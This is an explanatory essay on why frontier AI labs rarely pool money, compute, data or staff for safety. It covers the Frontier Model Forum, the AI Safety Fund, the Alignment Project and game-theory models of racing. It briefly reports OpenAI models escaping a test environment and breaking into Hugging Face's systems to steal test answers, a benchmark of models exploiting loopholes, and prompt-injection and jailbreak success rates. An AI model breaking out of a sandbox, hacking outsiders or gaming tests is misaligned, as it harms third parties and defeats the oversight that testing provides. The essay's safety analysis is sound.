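# Why AI Developers Rarely Pool Their Safety Resources

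## What does pooling safety resources mean, and how much is pooled now?

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (through its AI division, Google DeepMind) are the usual examples. The frontier moves as models improve, and definitions of it differ. Some laws use the number of operations needed to train a model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts the threshold at 10²⁵ operations in European Union law and 10²⁶ in the laws of California and New York. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body, uses relative performance. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. Several companies can meet that test at once, including some slightly behind the leader.

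### What safety staff do, and what they need

Every frontier lab employs safety staff, who try to identify and reduce the harm its models could do. They test models before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests, build filters around them, watch for misuse once customers have them, and study how the models work inside. The harms range from a chatbot helping somebody make a biological weapon to an autonomous agent breaking into other people's computers.

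Much of this work takes the form of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. One test of ability, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, about troubleshooting experiments on viruses. A model that scores well could, in principle, coach an amateur through dangerous laboratory work. The biosecurity group SecureBio wrote the test with money from a grant fund that appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*.

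Other evaluations measure how models behave. Gray Swan (2026), a testing company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, runs a public tracker with 17 sets of tests. One set gives a model 25 scenarios in which it could score well by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the real task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

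Red-teaming is testing in which people or other AI systems deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They may hide a malicious instruction in a web page that the model will read, or look for a jailbreak, a repeatable technique for getting past the model's safeguards. Gray Swan draws on a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers. iAfrica reported that in Gray Swan's tests with hidden instructions, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open model from the chipmaker Nvidia. Google had the best result on this test but a very poor one on the loophole test, though with different models. This hints that the labs are good at different things.

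All of this takes computing power, or compute, chiefly time on specialised AI chips. Safety staff need it to run a model through thousands of test cases and to train small experimental models whose faults they can study. Product teams want the same chips. The work also requires access to the model itself, at varying depths. Outsiders usually send text through the interface that paying customers use and read the replies. A tester with deeper access might get a version without safeguards, or a view of the model's internal workings. The deepest access is to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and train the safeguards away. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. Most frontier labs closely guard the weights of their best models.

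A lab has four kinds of safety resources that it could in principle share with others: money, compute, evaluation data together with model access, and staff. Evaluation data means the test questions, the attacks that worked, the transcripts and the scores. It belongs with model access because testers need both good questions and a model to answer them to learn much. Gray Swan complains that the labs keep much of their evaluation data private. The company has an interest in saying so, since it offers an independent alternative, but the labs would be unlikely to deny it.

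### Five degrees of pooling

Pooling means that two or more developers put resources toward a common safety purpose under a shared rule about their use. Much contact between labs does not meet this definition. A lab that publishes a research paper helps its rivals, but no rule binds the paper's readers. Commercial contracts, such as the deal The Standard mentions between Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are not joint safety efforts either. They show that rivals can do business when both expect to profit. Giving a government access to models is also not pooling. Five developers, including xAI, now let a US government centre test their models before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026), but each deals with the government separately, and none gets to see another's model that way.

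What is left comes in degrees, which differ mainly in how much control over its own assets a lab gives up.

Exchanging information is the least demanding form of pooling, because each lab decides case by case what to tell the others. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats against them and worrying new capabilities.

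Testing one another's models goes further, because a competitor's staff choose the questions and see the failures. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025 and later came close to agreeing on a contract to repeat it, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*.

With a common fund, a lab contributes money and others have a say in who receives it. The example closest to the industry is the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors set up in 2023. The Forum's annual report describes it as a $12 million initiative.

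Pooling staff or facilities would mean putting employees of several labs on one team, or sharing a cluster of chips for safety research. Team members would see the other labs' methods, and probably their unreleased models. No frontier labs are publicly known to have done this.

A merger puts everything under one owner, so there are no longer separate companies to share resources. The closest recent example is from February 2026, when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) treats the merger as a commercial move that combined computing power, data and a coding business. SpaceX was not a rival AI lab, and safety played no visible part in the merger.

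The order is rough. A small payment to a common fund may burden a lab less than a thorough test by a competitor, even though the fund is higher on the list.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Most pooling between labs happens through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 with a joint statement, published on Google's site as *Frontier Model Forum*. They asked it to identify good safety practice, advance research, and pass information between companies and governments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum has had six members since.

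The Forum is a 501(c)(6) non-profit, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such bodies may lobby, and Fortune (2023) treated the new Forum as a possible lobby for the industry, but the Forum has a policy against lobbying. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that he would refrain from advocating specific measures. However, in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

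To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. According to a 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page, a member must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to supporting the Forum financially for at least three years.

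Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and their employees oversee it. The board has six seats, one for each company, and four of its six members work in policy or public affairs. The founders also promised to set up an advisory board within months, with a range of outside perspectives. The 2024 text of the Forum's *Our mission* still described this board, with members from academia and civil society, as a future plan, and the current text no longer mentions it. Judging by the Forum's own documents, nobody from outside the member companies has a formal role in directing it.

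The work falls into four streams: biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems themselves, and the written frameworks in which labs set out how they will handle severe risks. The biology stream brought internal and external experts together every two months. One result was a paper on which test results labs should publish, which they should show only to trusted experts, and which they should keep to themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a more recent product, a common scale for jailbreaks in the cyber domain. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Security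 experts from the member companies wrote the scale together, and outsiders can comment until 21 December 2026.

These are useful, because two labs that rate the same jailbreak differently cannot easily agree on which vulnerabilities to fix first. But nearly all of them are shared vocabulary and methods. The founding statement put a strong initial focus on a public library of evaluations and benchmarks, but no such library appears among the Forum's publications. The closest thing is a handful of test sets, such as the virology one, that came out of the AI Safety Fund's grants.

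The Forum's annual report lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. With six members, the 2025 figure equals about $500,000 per member company. The Forum publishes its spending only as percentages. Programmes accounted for 55% in one of the two years and 61% in the other, and most of the rest went on administration. If the Forum spent all its revenue, programmes cost between $1 million and $2 million a year. These figures evidently exclude grants from the AI Safety Fund, since a single round in November 2025 came to more than $5.2 million.

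### Who is outside

Many AI developers are not among the six members. The most conspicuous absentee is xAI, which Axios described in August 2026 as making a comeback in the AI race. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are also missing. So are start-ups, most of which the entry conditions would exclude, since few can promise three years of funding or show that they can deploy a frontier model at scale.

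For Chinese developers, the application is not the only obstacle to joining the Forum. Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals can speed up their own progress through adversarial distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another company's model, against that company's terms, to copy its abilities. The copy gains the abilities without the safeguards. He noted that DeepSeek has been accused of doing this to American models. The Forum thus regards some outside developers partly as a threat that its members should guard against together.

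The Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance has more than 120 members and has proposed a confidential exchange for security incidents and near-misses with AI agents, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Becomes The Newest Member Of Nvidia-Led Open Secure AI*. Its members have mostly contributed open-source security tools, which companies lose little by sharing. A smaller group made up of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may matter more. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with the other two on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three companies were reportedly planning a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

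### The scale so far

A government runs the largest shared fund that several frontier developers pay into. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, manages the Alignment Project, which funds research on getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend. Its first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with up to £1 million for each. The backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, but also several governments and charities, so the companies supplied only part of the money. GovConExec puts OpenAI's contribution at $7.5 million, two and a half times the Frontier Model Forum's total revenue for 2025. The project is also the main example of shared compute, because it offers researchers access to computing resources. The grants go to researchers who apply for them, so even here the labs' own safety teams do not work together.

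| Resource | Largest known arrangement | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Alignment Project | Over £27 million, including public and charitable money |
| Compute | Alignment Project | Computing access for grant-holders |
| Evaluation data and model access | Forum's information-sharing agreement; OpenAI–Anthropic tests | Six companies, voluntary; two companies |
| Staff | Forum's working groups | Members' employees, for meetings and joint drafting |

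## What would rivals gain by pooling, and why might each hold back?

AI labs can reuse the results of a rival's safety work. If Anthropic found a reliable way to stop an AI agent from obeying hidden instructions in web pages, Google could apply the method to its own agents and Anthropic would still have it. Two labs that shared the work would also avoid paying for the same discovery twice.

Rivals would also benefit if pooling prevented accidents at other companies. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face had no part in the test but had to contain the intrusion. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the breach caused alarm well beyond OpenAI.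 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. After a worse accident, every developer, including the careful ones, could face tighter rules and lose customers.

### Why safety knowledge is partly a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude people who haven't paid. Clean air is the standard example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, asked how well AI safety fits this definition. The inputs fit badly, because a chip running one lab's tests cannot run another's at the same time, and the same goes for a researcher's working day. The resulting knowledge fits much better, though a lab can keep a technique secret for a while. Protection from accidents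 is harder to withhold, since a lab that prevents its model from attacking other companies' computers makes those companies safer whether or not they paid.

This creates an incentive to free ride, or to benefit from others' contributions without contributing. The lab that does the work bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so Blomquist and colleagues expect companies to spend too little.

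The problem is worse for some kinds of safety work than for others. Common testing standards improve as more labs contribute. But basic precautions protect everyone only as well as the most careless developer applies them, so a careful lab may see little point in spending more while a rival spends nothing. A technical breakthrough, such as a way to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended, has to be made only once for everyone to benefit, so each lab may wait for another to pay for it.

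### A game with two labs

In a simple example, two labs can each pay 10 into a common safety fund. Every unit in the fund reduces each lab's expected accident losses by 0.6, whoever paid it.

| | Lab B pays | Lab B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pays** | A +2, B +2 | A −4, B +6 |
| **Lab A does not pay** | A +6, B −4 | A 0, B 0 |

If both labs pay 10, the fund holds 20 and each lab saves 12, for a net gain of 2. If only A pays, each lab saves 6, so A loses 4 and B gains 6.

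Lab A does better by keeping its money whether or not Lab B pays. It gets 6 instead of 2 if B pays, and 0 instead of −4 if B doesn't. The same reasoning applies to B, so neither pays and both miss the 2 they would each get if both paid. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example of a collective-action problem. Each unit costs the lab that pays for it 1 and returns only 0.6 to that lab, although the two labs together get 1.2. Benefits to the public don't change the labs' choice, so they would still keep their money even if each unit also saved outsiders 5.

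Trust does not help either if the game is played once. Even if A were certain that B would pay, A would gain 4 by keeping its own 10.

This can change if the labs face the same choice every year. Suppose each lab contributes until the other fails to, then never contributes again. Let *w* be the weight a lab gives to next year's gains relative to this year's. Steady cooperation is worth 2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + …, or 2/(1 − *w*). Cheating is worth 6 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when 2/(1 − *w*) ≥ 6, or *w* ≥ 2/3. At a weight of 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 20, but at 0.5 it is worth only 4, so the lab does better by cheating.

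A high enough weight makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two labs that expect nothing from each other can keep contributing nothing indefinitely. Each lab must also be able to see whether the other contributed. This is easy to check with money but much harder with staff or test results, because a lab could send its weaker researchers or withhold its most embarrassing findings.

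### A short future

The weight a lab gives to the future depends on both its patience and how likely it thinks the game is to continue. If a lab sees a 40% chance each year that somebody will win the race for good, its weight cannot exceed 0.6, and annual cooperation fails.

This worry is pressing because many people at the labs expect AI to take over much of AI research soon. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July by employees of several frontier labs, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating that research. The first lab to do so might improve its models so quickly that no rival could catch up. A lab that expects to win therefore has little reason to fear being cut out of a common fund later, and one that expects to lose has little future cooperation to protect.

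Shorter rounds would help. A 40% chance over a year is only about 4% in each month, so the weight on the next month's payment could be about 0.96. Two labs that made small monthly payments and could quickly check each other's might keep cooperating where a large annual commitment would fail. But the benefit disappears if a lab needs a year to discover that its rival has cheated.

### Making each lab pay for its own accidents

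Changing the law could also get labs to pay into the fund, even without repetition. Suppose labs had to pay for more of the damage their models cause to outsiders, so that each unit in the fund saved each lab 1.1 instead of 0.6. A lab that paid 10 on its own would save 11 and come out 1 ahead. If both paid, each would come out 12 ahead, compared with 11 for a lab that let the other pay alone. Each lab would therefore do better by paying, whatever its rival did. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for those who gain enough from a public good to supply it regardless of what others do.

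The labs are not richer in this version of the example, because liability makes accidents more expensive for them and their gains are counted from that worse starting point.

Liability has limits. A company cannot pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over. Courts may also struggle to trace diffuse harms, such as falling trust in online information, to any one developer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) raised both problems in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The rise to 1.1 is therefore most plausible for ordinary accidents and least plausible for the disasters that most worry safety researchers.

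### What happens in a race

The two-lab game leaves out speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes speed central to its model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", *e*. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

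Teams cut safety until the extra chance of winning no longer justifies the extra risk of disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster with *n* teams and enmity *e* is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. If μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

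A large μ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting, and this always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can raise the risk. In the two-team example, the danger rises from 50% to about 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities, because a narrow lead pushes the leader to take risks.

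Joint projects and shared discoveries could reduce enmity between labs, which is why the three researchers recommended them. But labs that work together also learn how close their rivals are, and that knowledge may or may not lead them to take more risk.

I would not read much into the percentages, because the model assumes a single race in which one winner takes everything and no team can pay for a precaution that makes its rivals safer. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that safety only ever slows a team down. The model gives a clear reason why close, hostile competition is dangerous, but it can't be used to estimate how dangerous the present race is.

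### How far the pessimism holds

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, accepted that competition could push developers into a race to the bottom on safety. But they pointed out that drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet don't generally race to the bottom. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs costly for the firms that sell them. On this view, people can change the payoffs that AI developers face.

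They identified five things that make a lab more likely to cooperate: more confidence that others will cooperate, more to gain if everyone does, less to lose if it cooperates alone, less to gain by cheating, and more to lose if everyone cheats. In the two-lab game, a fine of 5 for not paying would be enough, because cheating on a lab that pays would then earn 1 instead of 6, while paying would earn 2.

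Trust matters when a project works only if both labs join, as might be true of a common system for reporting incidents. Suppose each lab spends 10 to join and saves 12 if both do, but saves nothing if it joins alone. A lab that joins alone loses 10, so joining is worthwhile only if it thinks the chance that its rival will join is above 5/6. Unlike in the original game, a credible promise to join could be enough to get both labs to take part.

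The remedies proposed in 2019 included correcting false beliefs about rivals' intentions, collaborating on shared research problems, opening development to oversight, and rewarding labs that meet safety standards. Labs can cooperate in this sense and still compete fiercely over products, since they need only agree to keep up some acceptable level of safety work.

I think this answers the claim that a race to the bottom is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about the labs' current position. Askell and colleagues warned that close competition makes cooperation harder, and that rapid progress makes the problem more like a game played once. Both conditions now seem to hold. Rodriguez (2026) observed in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that each week a company waits, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. However, the Hugging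 Face breach probably made the shared danger more vivid. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first breach he had felt "viscerally".

### When safety research improves the product

In AI, sharing safety research may also help rivals build a better product. Blomquist and colleagues listed some work that is fairly easy to separate from product development, including tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, plans for responding to incidents, and shutdown mechanisms. Other work is hard to separate. Making a model more reliable reduces accidents and makes it more useful to customers. Better ways for people to supervise AI on difficult tasks may also help train more capable systems.

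In the two-lab game, suppose each unit a lab pays also shifts 0.2 units of business from that lab to its rival. If both pay, these transfers cancel out and each lab still gains 2. But a lab that pays alone now loses 6, while its rival gains 8. The weight the labs must place on the future to sustain cooperation rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

The problem is worse when one lab is ahead of the other. If only the leader's research has commercial value, the leader gives up 2 in business by sharing and gets none back. Its gain when both labs share falls to zero and the follower's rises to 4, so the lab with the more useful research has less reason to share it.

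Economists have studied a similar problem in industrial research. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that first choose how much research to do and then compete to sell the same product. A unit of research lowers a firm's own production cost by 1 and its rival's by β, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the spillover. Each additional unit of research costs more than the last.

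If the firms set their research budgets together but still compete for customers, they do more research than they would separately when β is above 0.5, and less when it is below. A firm's research helps its rival by lowering the rival's costs, and hurts it by making the firm a stronger competitor. In this model, the two effects cancel out when β is 0.5. Firms that decide together take both effects into account, so they do more research when it helps the rival on balance and less when it hurts.

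If the product of the model's demand and research-cost parameters is 2, joint decisions cut research by about 40% when the spillover is 0.2 and raise it by about 78% when the spillover is 0.8. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin corrected their ranking for small spillovers in a 1990 erratum. When the spillover is 0.4 or less, firms that decide everything separately come closest to the socially best amount of research. The two economists also expected general, early-stage research to spill over more than applied development.

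If that is right, the best candidates for joint work are basic questions, such as how to tell whether an AI model is deceiving its testers. A filter that a lab has tuned to its own product is a weaker candidate. This is only an analogy, though, because the economic model is about production costs and leaves out accidents. Including them would strengthen the case for joint research, since a lab benefits when its rivals' AI models are safer, even if it copies nothing from them. The economic model also assumes that partners stick to their agreed budgets, so it is more useful for predicting what labs would do under a binding contract than for explaining how they would come to sign one, even where competition law allowed it.

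The overlap between safety research and product work also gives labs a reason to pay for some safety research alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy published safety techniques and responsible practices attract talented staff. He wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then nearly always take more interest in that practice. This is his own account of his company's influence. He also conceded that the strategy works best for the leading lab, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that the strategy draws rivals into racing on capability as well as on safety. A lab can publish good safety research and use it to attract recruits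 without putting resources into a common pool.

### What the labs' own people believe

People at the labs now describe their situation much as the theorists do. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The published version had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that no actor is willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He also wanted labs to begin designing the coordination mechanisms themselves, before the US government got involved.

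The leaders have since repeated the point. In September, Amodei said Anthropic would act alone in giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but he thought common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress required coordination across the industry. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

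There are reasons to discount some of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for restraint. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that large labs could afford and start-ups could not. Blaming competition is also convenient for a company that wants to carry on. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that the leading labs could in theory slow down whenever they liked.

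Actions that slow a lab down are better evidence than statements. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. These cases count against the simplest version of the game, in which no lab ever makes a sacrifice alone. But Rodriguez also reported that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. This resembles the strategy in the repeated game, where a lab cooperates only as long as its rival does.

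Nearly all of these statements are about slowing down, which could make a lab lose its lead. Paying into a common fund for research that is easy to separate from the product would be a far smaller sacrifice. The race explains why no lab wants to stop first better than it explains why the labs' joint funds are so small.

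## Why do labs put so little money and computing power into common funds?

The main fund that the labs set up together has made only two rounds of grants in three years, even though money should be the easiest safety resource to pool. A lab can give money without revealing anything about its models, and its rivals can check that the money arrived. Any company able to train a frontier model could also afford to give far more than the labs have jointly given so far.

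### The AI Safety Fund

The four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, three months after the Forum itself. All four contributed, along with four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum usually gives the total as "$10 million+", although its annual report lists $12 million. Its descriptions of the fund don't include individual amounts, so they don't show how much came from the labs.

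The original design kept the companies at some distance from the grants. In *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the Frontier Model Forum appointed the Meridian Institute, an American non-profit consultancy, to run the fund. A committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grant-makers was to advise it. The money was mainly for new evaluations and red-teaming techniques.

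Meridian began the first round in April 2024. It approached researchers instead of holding an open competition and paid only for work on models already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Grantees therefore could not use the money to study a model before its release, when finding a fault is most useful. The round gave 12 recipients $4 million, an average of about $333,000 each, for work on tests for biological risks, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour in AI models. In November 2024 the fund published an update on its grants and news of a second round.

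The virology test described earlier was one product of the fund. The company Nemesys Insights wrote another, a set of about 1,000 prompts for testing whether a model would help somebody make a bacterial weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* explained in June 2025 that the prompts would stay private until reviewers had considered whether publishing them would be dangerous.

The fund's second call for proposals, on cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents, closed in January 2025, according to an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. In a notice dated 12 May, the fund's administrator, the Meridian Institute (2025), announced that it was winding down and laying off most of its staff. It blamed a decline in upcoming work and funding conditions for American non-profits. Nothing in the notice concerned AI. The Forum, which dates the announcement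 to June, took over the fund and has managed it directly since.

The Forum named the new grantees on 11 December 2025, about 11 months after the call had closed. Meridian's collapse probably explains some of the delay, but Meridian announced its closure four months after the call closed. Eleven months is a long wait in this field. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October 2026, so by the time a researcher who proposed testing AI agents receives the money, a quite different generation of agents may be in use.

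The second round was somewhat larger, at more than $5.2 million for 11 recipients, or about $475,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the projects, which were chosen from over 100 proposals. Several concerned biology. SecureBio received money to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and the California Institute of Technology received money to detect engineered proteins that imitate dangerous ones. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign studied the cyber risks of agents that can operate a computer, and Morgan State University compared people doing security work with and without AI. Apollo Research, which specialises in studying AI deception, planned to build monitors that detect scheming using only an agent's visible behaviour. Two other projects dealt with groups of AI agents that supervise or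 punish one another.

The two rounds total about $9.2 million, which would leave between $1 million and $3 million before the cost of running the fund, depending on which of the Frontier Model Forum's totals is right. The Forum intends to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety research. In August 2026 it still described this as a plan and mentioned no new donations. The latest news it listed about the fund was the December announcement.

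The Forum has also paid for research outside the fund. It and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, financed a laboratory study in which novices attempt a multi-step biological procedure, some with the help of an AI model and others with only the internet. Joint funding may suit this sort of project best, because every member needs to know whether its models make novices more dangerous, and all of them can learn this from a single large trial.

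### The scale of the fund

A $10 million fund is small compared with OpenAI's own use of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, so $10 million would cover about 17 researchers for a year. One in ten researchers used at least $23,000 a day, and the fund would cover one person at that level for less than two years.

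This comparison is rough. It uses list prices, which are presumably higher than OpenAI's own costs, and OpenAI counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. The choice of month matters even more. In an earlier report with the same title, OpenAI put the median in mid-August at just over $600 a day, and at that rate $10 million would last 67 researcher-years. Most of this AI use also had nothing to do with safety, so the figures give little idea of what a frontier lab could spare, though they do give an idea of the sums involved in its ordinary work.

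Redwood Research, a safety research non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That is at least three times what four of the world's richest AI developers and four philanthropic donors together put into the AI Safety Fund.

Affordability therefore cannot explain why the fund is so small. A shortage of applicants doesn't seem to explain it either, since the fund rejected about eight proposals for each one it accepted in the second round. Some of the rejected proposals were no doubt weak, but it would be surprising if only the best eleven were worth funding.

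### Grants that a lab controls itself

Labs do fund outside researchers, but they often prefer to do it alone. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in "Superalignment Fast Grants" in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. That was about the size of the AI Safety Fund, which four labs had launched two months earlier. The grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a $150,000 fellowship, half of it for compute and other research costs. OpenAI chose the subjects, which were close to those its own team was studying.

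Anthropic runs a fellowship for people who want to move into safety research, with a stipend, a compute budget and mentors from Anthropic's staff. Labs also give researchers credits to use the labs' models for free.

A lab that runs its own programme gets several things that a common fund cannot offer. It can direct the money at problems in its own models, and it can stop whenever it likes without letting down partners. Its staff meet promising researchers, some of whom it may later hire, and the lab gets all the public credit. If the research is published, rivals can still read it, so the programme produces some of the same public good as a common fund, but the sponsor meets the researchers and sees their ideas first.

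A donor to a common fund gets much less in return. The virology test is available to safety teams in general, including those at Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum after the fund began and do not appear among its donors. They pay membership fees to the Forum, and perhaps nobody asked them for more. But they can use the test whether or not they helped pay for it, and the theory of public goods predicts that contributions will be small in that situation.

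Philanthropy may further weaken the incentive, because a lab can leave independent safety research to charitable donors if they will pay for it anyway. Stan reported that the next wave of philanthropic funding for AI safety depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. Some of the wealth the labs create may therefore reach safety research through donors, even if the companies themselves give little.

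### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs, is a useful test of these explanations because several of the same companies pay into it and none of them is in charge. It began in July 2025 with £15 million. The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, a Canadian government institute and Schmidt Sciences, which had also contributed to the AI Safety Fund. In February 2026 the Institute announced another £12 million from a second group of donors, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives OpenAI's share as £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the £27 million total.

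The Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The first announcement named 60 winners. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a British government press release, reports that the winners represented eight countries.

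Many of the projects are only distantly related to any company's products. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose results are easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that separates making hypotheses from checking them. A lab that had to justify each grant to its product teams might well have rejected all three.

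OpenAI gave much the same reason for contributing. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it argued that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe, and said it wanted to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside the frontier labs. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that OpenAI also stressed that its money would not influence which projects were selected. The grant allowed the Institute to fund more of the proposals it had already vetted, which is further evidence that the Institute had run out of money before it ran out of good proposals.

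The companies have some presence in the project through its advisers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* identified one of them, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, as a member of OpenAI's board. Another, Sydney Levine, is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. The UK AI Security Institute asks the advisers to guide the project's direction and research focus, so they could in principle steer it toward subjects that suit the companies. This risk does not look large, because the advisers also include Bengio and several academics, and grantees are chosen through a separate process.

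At least one lab was willing to give $7.5 million and let somebody else decide how to spend it, which counts against the idea that labs will only pay for research they control. The government host may have been the deciding factor, since no rival gained from the arrangement and the Institute already had staff, reviewers and the authority to convene other donors. The payment may also have earned goodwill with a government that tests OpenAI's models. These motives are hard to separate. In any case, $7.5 million pays for only about 12 researcher-years on the October figures.

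The Alignment Project has not proved much more durable than the AI Safety Fund. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute promised to open applications for the next round that summer. By August, the Institute's *The Alignment Project* page described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the Institute still expected to make other academic grants. Neither fund has a guaranteed yearly income. Each depends on donors who gave once and on a host organisation with other responsibilities. A research group that hires people for several years needs more certainty, so it will probably look to a philanthropic funder or a lab instead.

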